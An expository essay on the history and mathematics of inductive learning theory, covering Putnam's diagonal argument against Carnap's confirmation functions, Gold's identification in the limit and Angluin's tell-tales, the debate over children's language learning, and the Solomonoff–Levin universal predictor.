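In the radio talk Putnam described an inductive logic as a design for a learning machine. He argued that if there were one correct degree of confirmation, a machine that used it to make predictions would be the "cleverest possible" one. The diagonal argument rules out such a machine. For any computable machine, there is a stream on which it fails. We can build a second machine that predicts this stream as long as the data agree with it, and copies the first machine once they don't. The second machine learns every pattern that the first one learns, and also learns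 the stream on which the first one fails.

Carnap had not claimed that a cleverest machine was possible. In 1950 he was reluctant to commit himself to the idea of an "inductive machine", and he presented c\* as an improvement on earlier proposals without claiming that it was the best possible function. In the preface to *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he noted that, for any two inductive methods, there are possible worlds in which the first wins more bets than the second. This is compatible with Putnam's result, since the second machine may do worse than the first before it starts copying the first. Putnam acknowledged that Carnap did not believe in a perfect prediction machine, but thought Carnap's assumptions committed him to one.

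Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, argues that Carnap wanted to give scientists a way to state their inductive assumptions precisely, and regarded the choice between systems as a practical matter. On this reading, Carnap can accept that every function misses some patterns and advise scientists to pick one suited to their problem. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest project. But if Putnam is right that scientists can eventually discover any computable pattern, no single function will describe how they do it.

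Putnam thought that a different kind of method could succeed where confirmation functions fail. In his version of the *hypothetico-deductive method*, people propose hypotheses during the inquiry. At each stage the method accepts the earliest proposal that the data have not yet refuted, and uses it to predict the next observation. This is learning by enumeration with a list that grows. Suppose the stream repeats 1, 1, 0, 0, and scientists propose first that every bit is 1, then that the bits alternate starting with 1, and then the true hypothesis. The second bit refutes the alternating hypothesis, and the third refutes the hypothesis that every bit is 1. From then on the method accepts the true hypothesis as soon as someone has proposed it. In general, if anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method eventually settles on it.

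Putnam preferred this method partly because it gives theories a role in prediction. A confirmation function takes observations as input and returns a probability for the next one, without anyone having to think of a theory. Carnap had concluded in 1950 that predictions do not require laws. Putnam disagreed because he found it incredible that a computer supplied with all the observations could predict as well as the best possible scientist equipped with the best possible theories.

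### Carnap's replies

Carnap answered that he had never assumed an ordered domain. His published functions apply to collections of individuals with no order except the order in which someone happens to observe them, such as the balls in an urn. Patterns like 1, 0, 1, 0 depend on order, so he said Putnam's difficulties didn't affect his published methods.

This is a fair description of his published work, but it only postpones the problem. Scientists study sequences of events in time, and Carnap acknowledged that inductive logic would eventually need to take order into account. He planned to develop languages in which names for individuals indicate their positions. Sterkenburg argues that, for such languages, Carnap should have agreed with Putnam that a system is inadequate if it cannot learn that position matters.

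Carnap's other reply was to limit the patterns that a confirmation function must learn to *laws of finite span*, in which the probabilities for the next bit depend only on a fixed number of bits immediately before it. The alternating pattern has a span of one, because each bit is the opposite of the one before. The prime-number pattern has no finite span. Positions 24 to 28 and 90 to 94 all contain 0s, but position 29 contains a 1 and position 95 contains a 0, so the last five bits don't determine the next one. Longer windows fail in the same way because there are arbitrarily long gaps between primes. Carnap thought excluding such patterns did no harm, because "no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law".

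The restriction avoids Putnam's theorem, at least for laws that fix each bit with certainty. A law with a span of one bit specifies what follows a 0 and what follows a 1, so there are only four such laws. There are sixteen with a span of two bits, and finitely many for each longer span. A computer can therefore list all laws of finite span, together with every possible choice of opening bits, and learning by enumeration will eventually find the true one. The diagonal argument still produces a computable stream on which this method fails, but that stream doesn't follow a law of finite span, so Carnap's background assumptions exclude it.

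Putnam had already rejected this way out in his essay. He held that existing inductive methods can establish the prime-number law, and that an adequate reconstruction of them must be able to do the same. He seems right about this example. If an astronomer received a signal with pulses in seconds 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and the pattern continued for an hour, she would hypothesize that the pulses come at the primes and rely on that hypothesis. It hardly matters that physicists don't currently expect to find such a law.

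The example gives much weaker support to condition (I), which covers every computable pattern, including those that would take a billion-line program to describe. Putnam needed to claim that scientists would eventually discover all of these too. Carnap could have conceded the prime-number law, added it and many similar laws to his list, and still denied that anyone can learn every computable pattern.

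Carnap also discussed Putnam's suggestion that whether a hypothesis is accepted might depend on which hypotheses scientists have actually proposed, and in what order. This raises the question of whether Putnam's method succeeds because it is better than a confirmation function, or only because it is given more information.

### Where do the hypotheses come from?

Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour pointed out in *Reliability, Realism, and Relativism* (1994) that Putnam's method relies on a "hypothesis stream", a supply of proposals that comes from outside the method. The method learns every computable pattern only if the supply includes them all, and no computer program can produce such a supply.

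Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* gives the proof, which is another diagonal argument. Suppose a program could list all the computable streams as S₁, S₂, S₃, … and could compute any bit of any stream on the list. We could then write a program for the stream whose first bit is the opposite of the first bit of S₁, whose second bit is the opposite of the second bit of S₂, and so on. This stream is computable, but it differs from every stream on the list in at least one place.

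If we count the supply of hypotheses as part of Putnam's method, then either the supply leaves out some computable patterns or the method is not computable. If we don't count it, the method gets help that no computer program could provide, and Kelly, Juhl and Glymour ask "why are Carnap's methods denied the same privilege?" Putnam gave no evidence that scientists' creative intuition can produce a list of hypotheses that no program could, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could find out.

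Putnam saw part of the difficulty. He wrote that any method whose predictions depend only on the observations so far will share the defect of Carnap's functions, because either its predictions will not be computable in practice or it will miss some law. He therefore let acceptance depend on the proposals people happen to make.

Kelly, Juhl and Glymour suggested making Putnam's comparison more precise by treating the hypothetico-deductive method as an *architecture*, meaning a recipe for building particular methods from particular lists of hypotheses. The architecture is universal in the sense that, for every computable pattern, we can use it to build a computable method that learns that pattern, so a scientist never has to break the recipe's rules to learn one. But they doubted that this would rescue Putnam, since he would be recommending a recipe while calling every particular method built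 from it inadequate.

Sterkenburg adds a more basic objection, which is that Carnap can have a universal architecture too. A *Bayesian* method starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each one a positive *prior* probability, or weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Write w(*h*) for the weight of hypothesis *h*, and *h*(*x*) for the probability that *h* gives to a finite sequence of bits *x*. If *h* specifies every bit, then *h*(*x*) is 1 when *x* agrees with *h* and 0 when it doesn't. The method gives *x* the probability

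P(*x*) = Σ w(*h*) *h*(*x*),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses on the list. To predict the next bit, it divides the probability of the data with that bit added by the probability of the data alone. In practice this means crossing out the refuted hypotheses and scaling up the weights of the others until they add up to 1 again.

We can choose the weights so that this method makes the same predictions as Putnam's. If the first hypothesis has weight 2/3, the second 2/9, the third 2/27, and so on, then every hypothesis has twice as much weight as all the later ones put together. After any amount of data, the earliest unrefuted hypothesis, which is the one Putnam's method would accept, has at least 2/3 of the remaining weight, so the method gives a probability of at least 2/3 to whatever that hypothesis predicts. Once the data have refuted all the false hypotheses ahead of the true one,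 the probability of the correct next bit stays at or above 2/3, as condition (I) requires.

In the radio talk, Putnam had asked for a confirmation function that would always prefer the earliest hypothesis compatible with the data in some ordering by simplicity. Sterkenburg points out that a Bayesian method does this if its weights decrease quickly enough. The method still converges if they decrease more slowly, as long as every hypothesis on the list has a positive weight. If the list leaves out the true hypothesis, however, neither Putnam's method nor the Bayesian one is guaranteed to succeed.

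The two methods still differ in that Putnam's can accept a hypothesis first proposed during an inquiry, whereas a standard Bayesian method needs the whole list of hypotheses at the start. A Bayesian could reserve some probability for later proposals, but this would violate Carnap's original definition, which required probabilities to depend on the evidence alone. Carnap was willing to consider this change, so the difference doesn't give Putnam much of an advantage.

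Sterkenburg also thinks that Bayesian methods can satisfy Putnam's demand that predictions rely on theories, because we can describe any confirmation function as a weighted average of hypotheses. This argument is less convincing, because the average may include only one hypothesis, the confirmation function itself. Someone who applies Laplace's rule doesn't start using theories merely because we describe the rule this way. Putnam could still say that scientists need theories they understand and can criticize, but this would be a claim about how people do science, and his diagonal argument doesn't support it.

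Belot's more recent results make the comparison less favourable to Putnam. He asks which *sets* of patterns a single computable learner can predict. Some computable learners can predict every pattern in a set that no computable learner by enumeration can predict. But for every set that a computable learner can predict, there is a computable Bayesian learner that can predict it too. The drawback of this range is that Bayesian learners don't in general become highly confident in their predictions, however much data they receive. Still, if we judge methods only by which patterns they eventually predict, as Putnam did, Bayesian methods do better than the one he recommended.

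So the diagonal argument gives us no reason to prefer Putnam's method to Carnap's. The impossibility result still holds, and it doesn't depend on probability. For any computable method that predicts the next bit from the data alone, we can construct a computable stream that always does the opposite of what the method predicts, so the method gets every bit wrong. Avoiding this result requires dropping one of the assumptions. Carnap restricted the patterns, Putnam added an outside source of hypotheses, and the American researcher Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a universal predictor in 1964, had to give up computability.

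The result may also apply to scientists. Suppose a computer could simulate a scientific community, including how its members think of new hypotheses, and the community learns about a data stream only by observing it. Then there is a computable pattern that the community will never learn to predict, even if it works forever. In that case, Putnam was wrong to claim that our actual methods would eventually discover every computable pattern, and a confirmation function is not defective because it also cannot do so.

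## Gold, Putnam and identification in the limit, 1965 to 1980

In March 1965, *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published two papers, one by Putnam and one by E. Mark Gold, on what a computer program can determine if it is allowed to revise its answers. Gold, an American physicist who had recently turned to mathematics, applied the same idea in 1967 to learning a language from examples.

### Programs that may revise their answers

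Mathematicians call a set of numbers *decidable* if some program, given any number, eventually stops and reports correctly whether the number is in the set. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, relaxed this definition by letting the program change its answer any finite number of times. Only the last answer counts, and nobody has to be able to tell whether the current answer is the last. Gold, in *Limiting recursion*, described a program that produces an endless sequence of guesses and solves a problem "in the limit" if its guesses eventually settle on the right answer.

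The halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever, shows how much this helps. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in the ordinary sense, but deciding it in the limit is easy. We run the given program one step at a time, answer "never halts" for as long as it is running, and switch permanently to "halts" if it stops. The answer is right from the start if the program runs forever, and otherwise is right from the moment the program stops, even if that takes a billion steps.

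Suppose, for example, that a program looks for positive whole numbers with *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *c*⁴ = *d*⁴, trying *d* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halts if it finds any. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that there are none. Our procedure likewise answers "never halts" while the search goes through the first 422,480 values of *d*. At the next value the search succeeds, because 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴, and the answer changes to "halts". A similar search for *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ never succeeds, so the procedure correctly answers "never halts" forever, although no amount of running the search would prove that answer.

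This problem has the same structure as the raven problem. Each step that the program keeps running corresponds to a black raven, and stopping corresponds to a nonblack one. Putnam noticed the parallel and described sets of this kind as decidable by "empirical" means, because someone who always trusts the latest answer will eventually be right but never be sure of it. An earlier version of the paper, *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski's* (Putnam 1961), used the phrase "Humean induction".

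The parallel is imperfect because a mathematician can read the program and may find a proof that it never halts, as Euler essentially did for cubes, while the ornithologist has nothing comparable to read.

The halting procedure changes its answer at most once, but other questions need more changes. Suppose we want to know whether an even number of the programs on a list will halt. We start with "yes", since none has halted yet and zero is even, and change the answer each time another program halts. A list of ten programs may require ten changes, and no procedure can handle lists of every length with a fixed maximum number of changes. Putnam proved that a fixed maximum is enough for exactly those sets we can define by applying "and", "or" and "not" to finitely many sets whose members a program can list.

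### Which sets a program can decide in the limit

A set A is *limit-computable* if there is a computable function f(*x*, *n*), giving the program's answer about *x* at stage *n*, such that

lim f(*x*, *n*) = 1 if *x* is in A, and lim f(*x*, *n*) = 0 if *x* is not in A,

where *n* goes to infinity. The only answers are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so having a limit means that the answer eventually stops changing.

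Putnam proved that these are exactly the sets that logicians call Δ₂ ("delta-two"). For a Δ₂ set A, we can write both "*x* is in A" and "*x* is not in A" in the form "there is an *a* such that, for every *b*, R(*x*, *a*, *b*)", each with its own condition R that a program can check for any given values. The halting problem is Δ₂ because "the program never halts" means that it is still running at every step *b*, and "the program halts" means that it has stopped by some step *a*.

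One half of the proof is short. If a program decides A in the limit and *x* is in A, then there is a stage *a* such that the answer is "yes" at every stage *b* from *a* on. This statement has the required form, and so does the matching one for "no" when *x* is not in A.

For the other half, let R₁ be the condition for membership and R₂ the condition for non-membership. We list the hypotheses "*a* = 0 satisfies R₁ for every *b*", "*a* = 0 satisfies R₂ for every *b*", "*a* = 1 satisfies R₁ for every *b*", and so on. Each false hypothesis can be refuted by a single value of *b*. The true ones all give the same answer about *x*, because *x* can't be both in A and outside it. So the program keeps checking more values of *b* and gives the answer of the first hypothesis it hasn't yet refuted. This is learning by enumeration, and the answer eventually stops changing for the same reason as in the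 ravens example.

Logicians now call the result Shoenfield's limit lemma. The logician Terwijn also describes the same sets as those a program could decide in the ordinary sense if it had the answers to the halting problem.

Some questions cannot be decided even in the limit, such as whether a program halts on *every* input. A diagonal argument like Putnam's from 1963 proves this. Suppose that some program M could decide the question in the limit. A standard theorem allows a program to refer to its own text, so we can write a program P that, on input *n*, runs M on P and halts once M has output "no" *n* times. If M settles on "yes", it has output "no" only finitely often, so P runs forever on all large enough inputs and "yes" is wrong. If M settles on "no", it outputs "no" infinitely often, so P halts on every input and "no" is wrong.

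### Gold's model of language learning

In "Language Identification in the Limit" (1967), Gold treated a language as a set of finite strings of symbols from a fixed alphabet. One such language contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and every other string with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The learner receives information about an unknown language one item at a time and names a grammar after each item. A grammar here is a program that lists the strings in the language or tests whether a given string belongs to it. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct grammar.

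According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the set-up specifies in advance a class of possible languages and a way of presenting information about the unknown one. These are background assumptions in the same sense as the ornithologist's. Gold's main comparison was between two ways of presenting information:

- **Positive data**, which Gold called a *text*: every string in the language appears at least once, in any order and with any repetitions, and no other strings appear.
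- **Complete data**, which come from what Gold called an *informant*: every possible string eventually appears, with a label that says whether it belongs to the language.

A method identifies a class of languages if it succeeds on every permitted data stream for every language in the class. The table gives the main results, following Johnson's summary in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (2004).

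| Class of languages | Identifiable from positive data? | Identifiable from complete data? |
|---|---|---|
| All finite languages | Yes | Yes |
| All finite languages and the language of all strings | No | Yes |
| Regular: a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize the strings | No | Yes |
| Context-free: grammar rules replace a symbol whatever its neighbours are | No | Yes |
| Context-sensitive: grammar rules may depend on a symbol's neighbours | No | Yes |
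| Primitive recursive: a program can test strings using only loops whose length it fixes before starting them | No | Yes |
| Recursive: some program can test strings | No | No, for computable methods |

Learning by enumeration works with complete data because any two languages differ on at least one string, and the label on that string contradicts one of them. With positive data, a learner can still identify every finite language by conjecturing exactly the strings it has seen so far. Once every string in the language has appeared, this conjecture is right and never changes.

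### Why no method can identify Gold's class

Gold's theorem is that no method can identify, from positive data, a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. We can number the strings and work with sets of natural numbers instead. Let the class contain every finite set of natural numbers and the set **N** of all of them, and suppose that some method identifies this class. We build a data stream for it:

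1. Present 0 again and again until the method conjectures {0}.
2. Present 1 again and again until the method conjectures {0, 1}.
3. Present 2 again and again until the method conjectures {0, 1, 2}, and continue in this way with 3, 4 and every later number.

Each step must end. If the method never conjectured {0} in step 1, we would present 0 forever. That is a permitted stream for {0}, so the method would fail to identify {0}. If step 2 never ended, the stream would contain some 0s followed by 1s forever, and the method would fail to identify {0, 1}. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

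So every natural number eventually appears, which makes the whole stream a permitted one for **N**. But on this stream the method conjectures {0}, later {0, 1}, later {0, 1, 2}, and so on. It never settles on **N**, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies the class. The argument works for any other infinite set if we present its members in turn, and it doesn't assume that the method is computable.

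Here is a method that looks as if it might succeed. When the latest number is new, it conjectures **N**. When the latest number has appeared before, it conjectures the set of numbers seen so far. If the true set is finite, new numbers eventually stop arriving and the method settles on the right set. If the data are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, every number is new and the method is right from the start. But the three steps produce the following stream:

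| Latest number | Has it appeared before? | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | **N** |
| 0 | Yes | {0} |
| 1 | No | **N** |
| 1 | Yes | {0, 1} |
| 2 | No | **N** |
| 2 | Yes | {0, 1, 2} |

The method returns to **N** and abandons it infinitely often. It would identify the class if we could assume that numbers never repeat when the set is infinite, so whether it fails depends on the background assumptions about the order of the data.

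The theorem holds because positive data can contradict a hypothesis that is too narrow but never one that is too broad. If the true set is {0, 1} and the method conjectures {0}, a 1 will eventually arrive and contradict it. If the method conjectures **N** instead, every number that arrives will agree with the conjecture, so the data will never contradict it. Complete data would include the fact that 2 is not in the set, which refutes **N**.

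In the raven problem, we split an irrefutable hypothesis into refutable pieces. We can't do that with **N**, which is a single set. Nor can we order the list so that every set comes after all the narrower ones. The finite sets can be ordered this way, because each has only finitely many subsets. But infinitely many sets in the class are narrower than **N**, so **N** would never appear on the list.

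Johnson points out that the proof needs only an infinite series of languages, each containing the one before and something more, together with the union of them all. The languages don't have to be finite. For example, the proof also works for the class that contains **N** and, for every *n*, the set of odd numbers plus the first *n* even numbers, although every set in that class is infinite.

The theorem also applies only to identifying the language. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) showed that a learner can eventually produce only new, correct strings, even for classes of languages it can't identify.

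### Angluin's tell-tales

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out which classes of languages a learner can identify from positive data. Her condition is that every language L in the class has a *tell-tale*, a finite set T of strings from L such that no language in the class contains all of T and is a proper subset of L. After seeing all of T, a learner can conjecture L without the risk that the true language is a proper subset of it.

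Tell-tales are enough if we can arrange the languages in a list. (A computable learner also needs a program that lists the strings in each tell-tale.) At each stage the learner conjectures the first language on the list that contains all the data so far and whose tell-tale has fully appeared. The true language eventually meets both requirements and continues to meet them. A false language earlier on the list may lack some string of the true language, and that string eventually appears and rules it out. Otherwise the false language is broader than the true one, so its tell-tale includes a string outside the true language, which never appears. The learner therefore eventually settles on the true language.

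If some language L has no tell-tale, we can defeat any method by generalizing Gold's trick. Whatever finite part of L we have presented, some narrower language in the class contains all of it. We present strings from that narrower language until the method conjectures it. Then we add the next string of L, find another narrower language that contains everything presented so far, and repeat. The resulting stream presents all of L, but the method never settles on L.

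Gold's class fails the condition because **N** has no tell-tale. If *m* is the largest number in a finite set T, then {0, 1, …, *m*} contains all of T and is a proper subset of **N**.

By contrast, consider the class that contains, for each *k* ≥ 1, the set of positive multiples of *k*. The number *k* is a tell-tale for the multiples of *k*, because any set in the class that contains *k* also contains every multiple of *k* and so can't be narrower. A learner can identify this class by conjecturing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. After 12 it conjectures the multiples of 12, after 30 the multiples of 6, and after 9 the multiples of 3. Once *k* has appeared, the conjecture is correct and never changes. This class includes the set of all positive whole numbers and infinitely many narrower sets, so a class can be learnable even if it contains a broad hypothesis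 with infinitely many narrower alternatives.

### Positive data in science

Peirce and Reichenbach had left open which questions in general allow a guarantee of eventual success. Angluin's condition settles this for questions about which set the positive data come from. Scientists often have negative data too. A chemist who mixes two substances and sees no reaction learns that the pair doesn't belong on the list of reacting pairs. The ornithologist's stream can include nonblack ravens as well as black ones, so she can refute "all ravens are black".

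Palaeontologists are closer to Gold's learner. A fossil shows that a species was alive at a certain time, but a lack of fossils doesn't show that the species had died out. But if a palaeontologist has only finitely many hypotheses about when various species lived, she can identify the true one by preferring narrower hypotheses to broader ones. Any finite class has tell-tales, because one item in a tell-tale is enough to exclude each narrower rival. Positive data are therefore a serious obstacle only when infinitely many narrower hypotheses compete with a broader one.

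### The dispute over children's language

The psycholinguist Levelt recalled that linguists and psycholinguists at first completely ignored Gold's 1967 paper. A psychologist told Johnson that it had a "chilling effect" once psychologists heard about it. Children hear plenty of sentences, but adults don't systematically tell them which strings of words are not sentences, so children seem to learn from positive data. Gold proved that even the class of regular languages, which is too simple to include English, cannot be identified from such data.

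Some rationalists, who think that much of our knowledge is innate, took this as support. Johnson reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. If nothing restricts the languages children can hypothesize, then they can't learn a language without negative data, meaning information about what is not a sentence.
2. Children don't have negative data.
3. Children do learn their languages.
4. So something restricts their hypotheses. It is too complicated, and children need it too early, for them to have learned it, so it must be innate.

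Gold himself was more cautious. He suggested that the class of possible human languages might be much smaller than linguists' models implied, that children might receive negative data in a form nobody had recognized, or that the order in which they hear sentences might be restricted.

Johnson shows that several critics of the argument misunderstood the theorem. It depends on how the languages in the class overlap, but Terrence Deacon thought that it depends on the complexity of grammatical rules. If no two languages share a sentence, one sentence is enough to identify any of them, however complicated they are. The theorem also covers every possible learning method, including heavily biased ones, so other critics were wrong to object that Gold's learner had no biases.

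Jesse Prinz suggested that children predict what they will hear and treat a failed prediction as evidence that their grammar is wrong. A child who never hears sentences like "Kicked Mary the boy" could conclude that English doesn't allow them. Johnson replies that this is still a learning method, so the theorem covers it too. He is right, but his reply also shows how demanding Gold's standard is. For Prinz's child to fail, the speech she hears has to leave out a kind of sentence until she rules it out, then include it, and keep misleading her in similar ways forever, which no family's speech does.

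The main reply to the rationalist argument is that the class of candidates and the presentation of the data are both assumptions, and changing either can change the result. Nobody has shown that the languages a child could learn include every finite set of sentences. Gold's class includes, for example, a language with exactly seventeen sentences, which a child hardly needs to consider. Smaller classes can still be rich. In *Inductive Inference from Positive Data Is Powerful*, Shinohara studied a system of rules that can define every context-sensitive language, and showed that for every *n*, the languages definable with at most *n* rules are identifiable from positive data.

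Gold's theorem does not show whether a child's restrictions on candidate languages are specific to language or come from more general abilities, and innateness plays no part in his model. A rationalist may answer that the argument was meant to establish that the candidates are restricted, but this is true of every learner, including one that knows nothing about language. For example, the method that conjectures exactly the strings seen so far can identify only finite languages, and no one would call that restriction innate grammatical knowledge.

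Changing how the data are presented can have an even larger effect. Gold proved that a learner can identify every language whose strings a program can list, using only positive data, if a primitive recursive program generates the sequence of data and the learner's grammars only have to list a language's strings, not test whether a given string belongs to it. The learner searches through all primitive recursive programs for the first one whose output matches the data so far, then conjectures a grammar that lists whatever that program prints.

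Random data help only under some assumptions. According to *Learning from Random Text*, all languages whose strings a program can list become identifiable if we fix in advance how likely each string is to appear. If the learner must succeed whatever the probabilities are, the results stay close to Gold's. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, likewise note that Angluin's condition determines which classes are identifiable both from random strings and from strings in the worst possible order. So Prinz's child needs some idea of how often to expect a kind of sentence before she can learn much from its absence.

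Johnson's own objection is about what it means to learn. Heinz (2010) observes that theories of learning begin with a definition of learning, and that most of the disagreement is about which definition is correct. Johnson calls a class of languages *identifiable* if it meets Gold's standard and *acquirable* if normal children in normal surroundings reliably learn its languages, or something close enough, within their first few years. He cites an estimate that a child needs about 4,280,000 sentences. Gold's standard sets no limit on time or data, so a class could be identifiable even though no child would live long enough to learn its languages. A class could also be acquirable without being identifiable, because children don't have to cope with every possible data stream or end up with exactly their parents' language.

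This objection undermines the rationalist argument. The argument's third premise, that children do learn their languages, is plainly true if learning means acquisition, but Gold's theorem supports the first premise only if learning means identification. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what any calculator can compute but doesn't affect the sums that people do on calculators.

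Johnson goes further and concludes that the theorem has little psychological interest. That seems too strong, because the proof relies on a fact about positive data that also matters for ordinary children. If a child adopts a grammar that allows every English sentence and also "Kicked Mary the boy", no English sentence she hears will contradict it. Psychologists still have to explain why children avoid such grammars or how they give them up, whether through innate restrictions, expectations about frequency, or something else.

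## What a learner loses by being computable, 1964 to the present

Gold's theorem about positive data applies to every method, but Putnam's diagonal argument of 1963 applies only to computable ones. A learner with a list of all computable streams could eventually predict any of them by enumeration, but no computer program can produce that list. Solomonoff gave up computability to get a method that could still learn every computable stream. Later researchers asked how much a learner can do if it stays computable.

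### Solomonoff and Levin's universal predictor

In 1964 Solomonoff set out to find a method for extrapolating long sequences of symbols that would be at least as good as any other. He described the task in Carnap's terms, as finding how strongly the symbols so far confirm that a given symbol will come next. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin gave the method its modern form around 1970.

Levin considered programs that read the results of fair coin tosses and print bits as they go. For any finite sequence *x*, let m(*x*) be the chance that such a program's output begins with *x*. Suppose a program reads one toss, then prints 1s forever if it is heads, and prints a single 0 and stops if it is tails. Then m(1), m(11) and m(111) are all 1/2. m(0) is also 1/2, but m(00) and m(01) are both 0. Ordinary probabilities for 00 and 01 would add up to the probability of 0. Here they add up to less because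 the program may stop, so in general

m(*x*) ≥ m(*x*0) + m(*x*1).

We can approximate m(*x*) from below by running the program on more and more sequences of tosses, for longer and longer, and adding up the probabilities of the sequences that have made it print *x* so far. This total never decreases, and it approaches m(*x*). But we may never know how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing for a long time could still print something later. Functions that a program can approximate in this way are *semi-computable measures*. In a *computable measure*, the two sides of the inequality are equal, the whole output has probability 1, and a program can calculate every value to any accuracy.

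Levin used the larger class because a program can list all the semi-computable measures by listing all the programs that generate them. No program can list just the computable ones, for much the same reason that none can list just the computable streams. Let m₁, m₂, … be the semi-computable measures, and give each a positive weight w(*i*), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The Solomonoff–Levin predictor is the mixture

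Q(*x*) = Σ w(*i*) mᵢ(*x*),

and the probability it gives to the next bit being 1 is Q(*x*1)/Q(*x*). This is the Bayesian method from the dispute over Carnap, with every semi-computable measure included as a hypothesis. There are many ways to choose the weights. A common one gives more weight to programs with shorter descriptions.

No term in the sum is negative, so Q(*x*) ≥ w(*i*) mᵢ(*x*) for every *i* and *x*. Mathematicians say that Q *dominates* each mᵢ.

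Convergence follows from this inequality. Suppose the true stream is computable and the measure that predicts it with certainty has weight 1/1024. That measure gives every beginning of the stream a probability of 1, so Q gives every beginning a probability of at least 1/1024. But the probability Q gives a beginning is at most the product of the probabilities it gave to each successive bit. If Q gave the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less eleven times, the product would be at most 1/2048, so this can happen at most ten times. By the same reasoning, Q gives the correct bit a probability of 0.99 or less at most 689 times. A similar bound holds for any threshold below 1, so the probability of the correct next bit approaches 1, although the bound doesn't tell us when the last lapse below a given threshold will occur.

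The argument also covers random sources, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Let μ be the true computable measure and w its weight. Adding up the logarithms of the ratios between the two forecasts gives

Σ ln [μ(next bit | data) / Q(next bit | data)] = ln [μ(*x*)/Q(*x*)] ≤ ln(1/w),

where the sum runs over the bits of *x*. Sterkenburg explains that the average value of each term is at least as large as a standard measure of the squared distance between the two forecasts. So the expected total of these distances is at most ln(1/w), even over an infinite future. If there were a positive chance that the forecasts would differ by more than some fixed amount infinitely often, the expected total would be infinite. Hence, with probability 1, Q's forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

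### Sterkenburg's reply to Solomonoff and Levin

Q meets Putnam's demand that the method eventually predict every computable pattern, so by his theorem it cannot be computable. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi nevertheless suggested that Solomonoff's theory may solve Hume's problem. Sterkenburg replies that this would require the list of hypotheses to include everything that could be true, which the list does not. The assumption that the source of the data is computable, or even semi-computable, needs a separate justification.

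Sterkenburg then considers a better defence, which treats the measures in the mixture as competing prediction methods. If a method's loss on each bit is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that bit, then Q's total loss exceeds that of method *i* by at most ln(1/w(*i*)). This bound holds for every sequence, so it requires no assumption about the source of the data. The defence resembles Reichenbach's argument for the straight rule, since Q succeeds if any of the competing methods does. If the semi-computable measures included every possible method, Q would be what Putnam called the "cleverest possible" learning machine.

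A forecaster needs the ratio Q(*x*1)/Q(*x*), but approximating both parts from below doesn't approximate the ratio from below. Suppose that after an hour of computing, the approximations are 0.008 for Q(*x*1) and 0.010 for Q(*x*), which gives a forecast of 0.8. An hour later they might be 0.009 and 0.020, which lowers the forecast to 0.45.

No program can approximate Q's forecasts from below. Such a program could confirm in finite time that a forecast was above 1/2, whenever it was. Putnam's construction, which adds a 1 each time the program confirms that another 0 has a probability above 1/2, would then give a computable stream in which infinitely many bits had a probability below 1/2. This is impossible, because Q learns every computable stream.

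A program can still compute Q's forecasts in the limit, in the sense that Putnam and Gold defined in 1965. But if we count all limit-computable forecasts as methods, Q is not the best of them. A program that had the answers to the halting problem could calculate any limit-computable forecast and use the diagonal argument to produce a stream on which that forecast fails. The stream is limit-computable too, so some other limit-computable method predicts it perfectly. We could allow more powerful methods by giving programs the answers to harder problems, but the same argument applies at every level. Sterkenburg concludes that no level contains a best method.

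This means Q cannot be called the best of all methods, but the theorem about computable sources still holds. The theorem is less useful than it sounds, because anyone who wants a forecast from Q has to stop approximating at some point. If a program determines when to stop, the resulting method is computable, and Putnam's argument provides a computable stream that it never learns to predict.

### What enumeration misses

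Gold studied the learning of functions as well as languages. The learner sees the values *f*(0), *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on of an unknown function *f*, and after each value it names a program. The function is *total*, meaning it has a value for every number, and some program computes it. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on one program that computes *f*. We number all possible programs 0, 1, 2, ….

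A learner that doesn't have to be computable can learn every computable function by enumeration, so no other method can learn more of them. To use enumeration, a computable learner needs a *computable list*, which means that a single program can calculate any value of any function on the list. No such list contains every computable function. Jānis Bārzdiņš in 1971, and Lenore and Manuel Blum in 1975, found that a computer can use other methods to learn some classes of functions that don't fit on any computable list.

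A function *f* is *self-describing* if its first value, *f*(0), is the number of a program that computes *f*. For example, if *f*(0) is 5,012, program 5,012 computes the whole function. A learner that knows *f* is self-describing can name program *f*(0) after one observation and never revise its answer.

Yet no computable list contains all the self-describing functions. Suppose *g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃, … were such a list. Since a program can refer to its own text, we can write one that returns its own number for input 0 and *gₙ*(*n*) + 1 for every other input *n*. This program computes a self-describing function that differs from each *gₙ* at input *n*, so it is not on the list.

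This learner succeeds only because someone has put the answer in the data, in a code it can read. No scientist can expect nature to do that. A computer can learn some classes without this trick, even though no computable list contains them. Stephan and Zeugmann (1999), in *On the Uniform Learnability of Approximations to Non-recursive Functions*, studied one such class from Blum and Blum's paper, which consists of computable approximations to the halting problem and is defined without self-reference. They proved that its learnability isn't robust, since a computable transformation of the functions can produce a class that no computer can learn.

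Belot reports a 1975 result by Podnieks on predicting the next bit of a binary stream. The result doesn't depend on coded messages. After *n* bits, Podnieks's method runs all programs numbered up to log₂ *n* in parallel until one reproduces the data so far and also gives a next bit, which the method then predicts. If no program does this, the method runs forever without answering.

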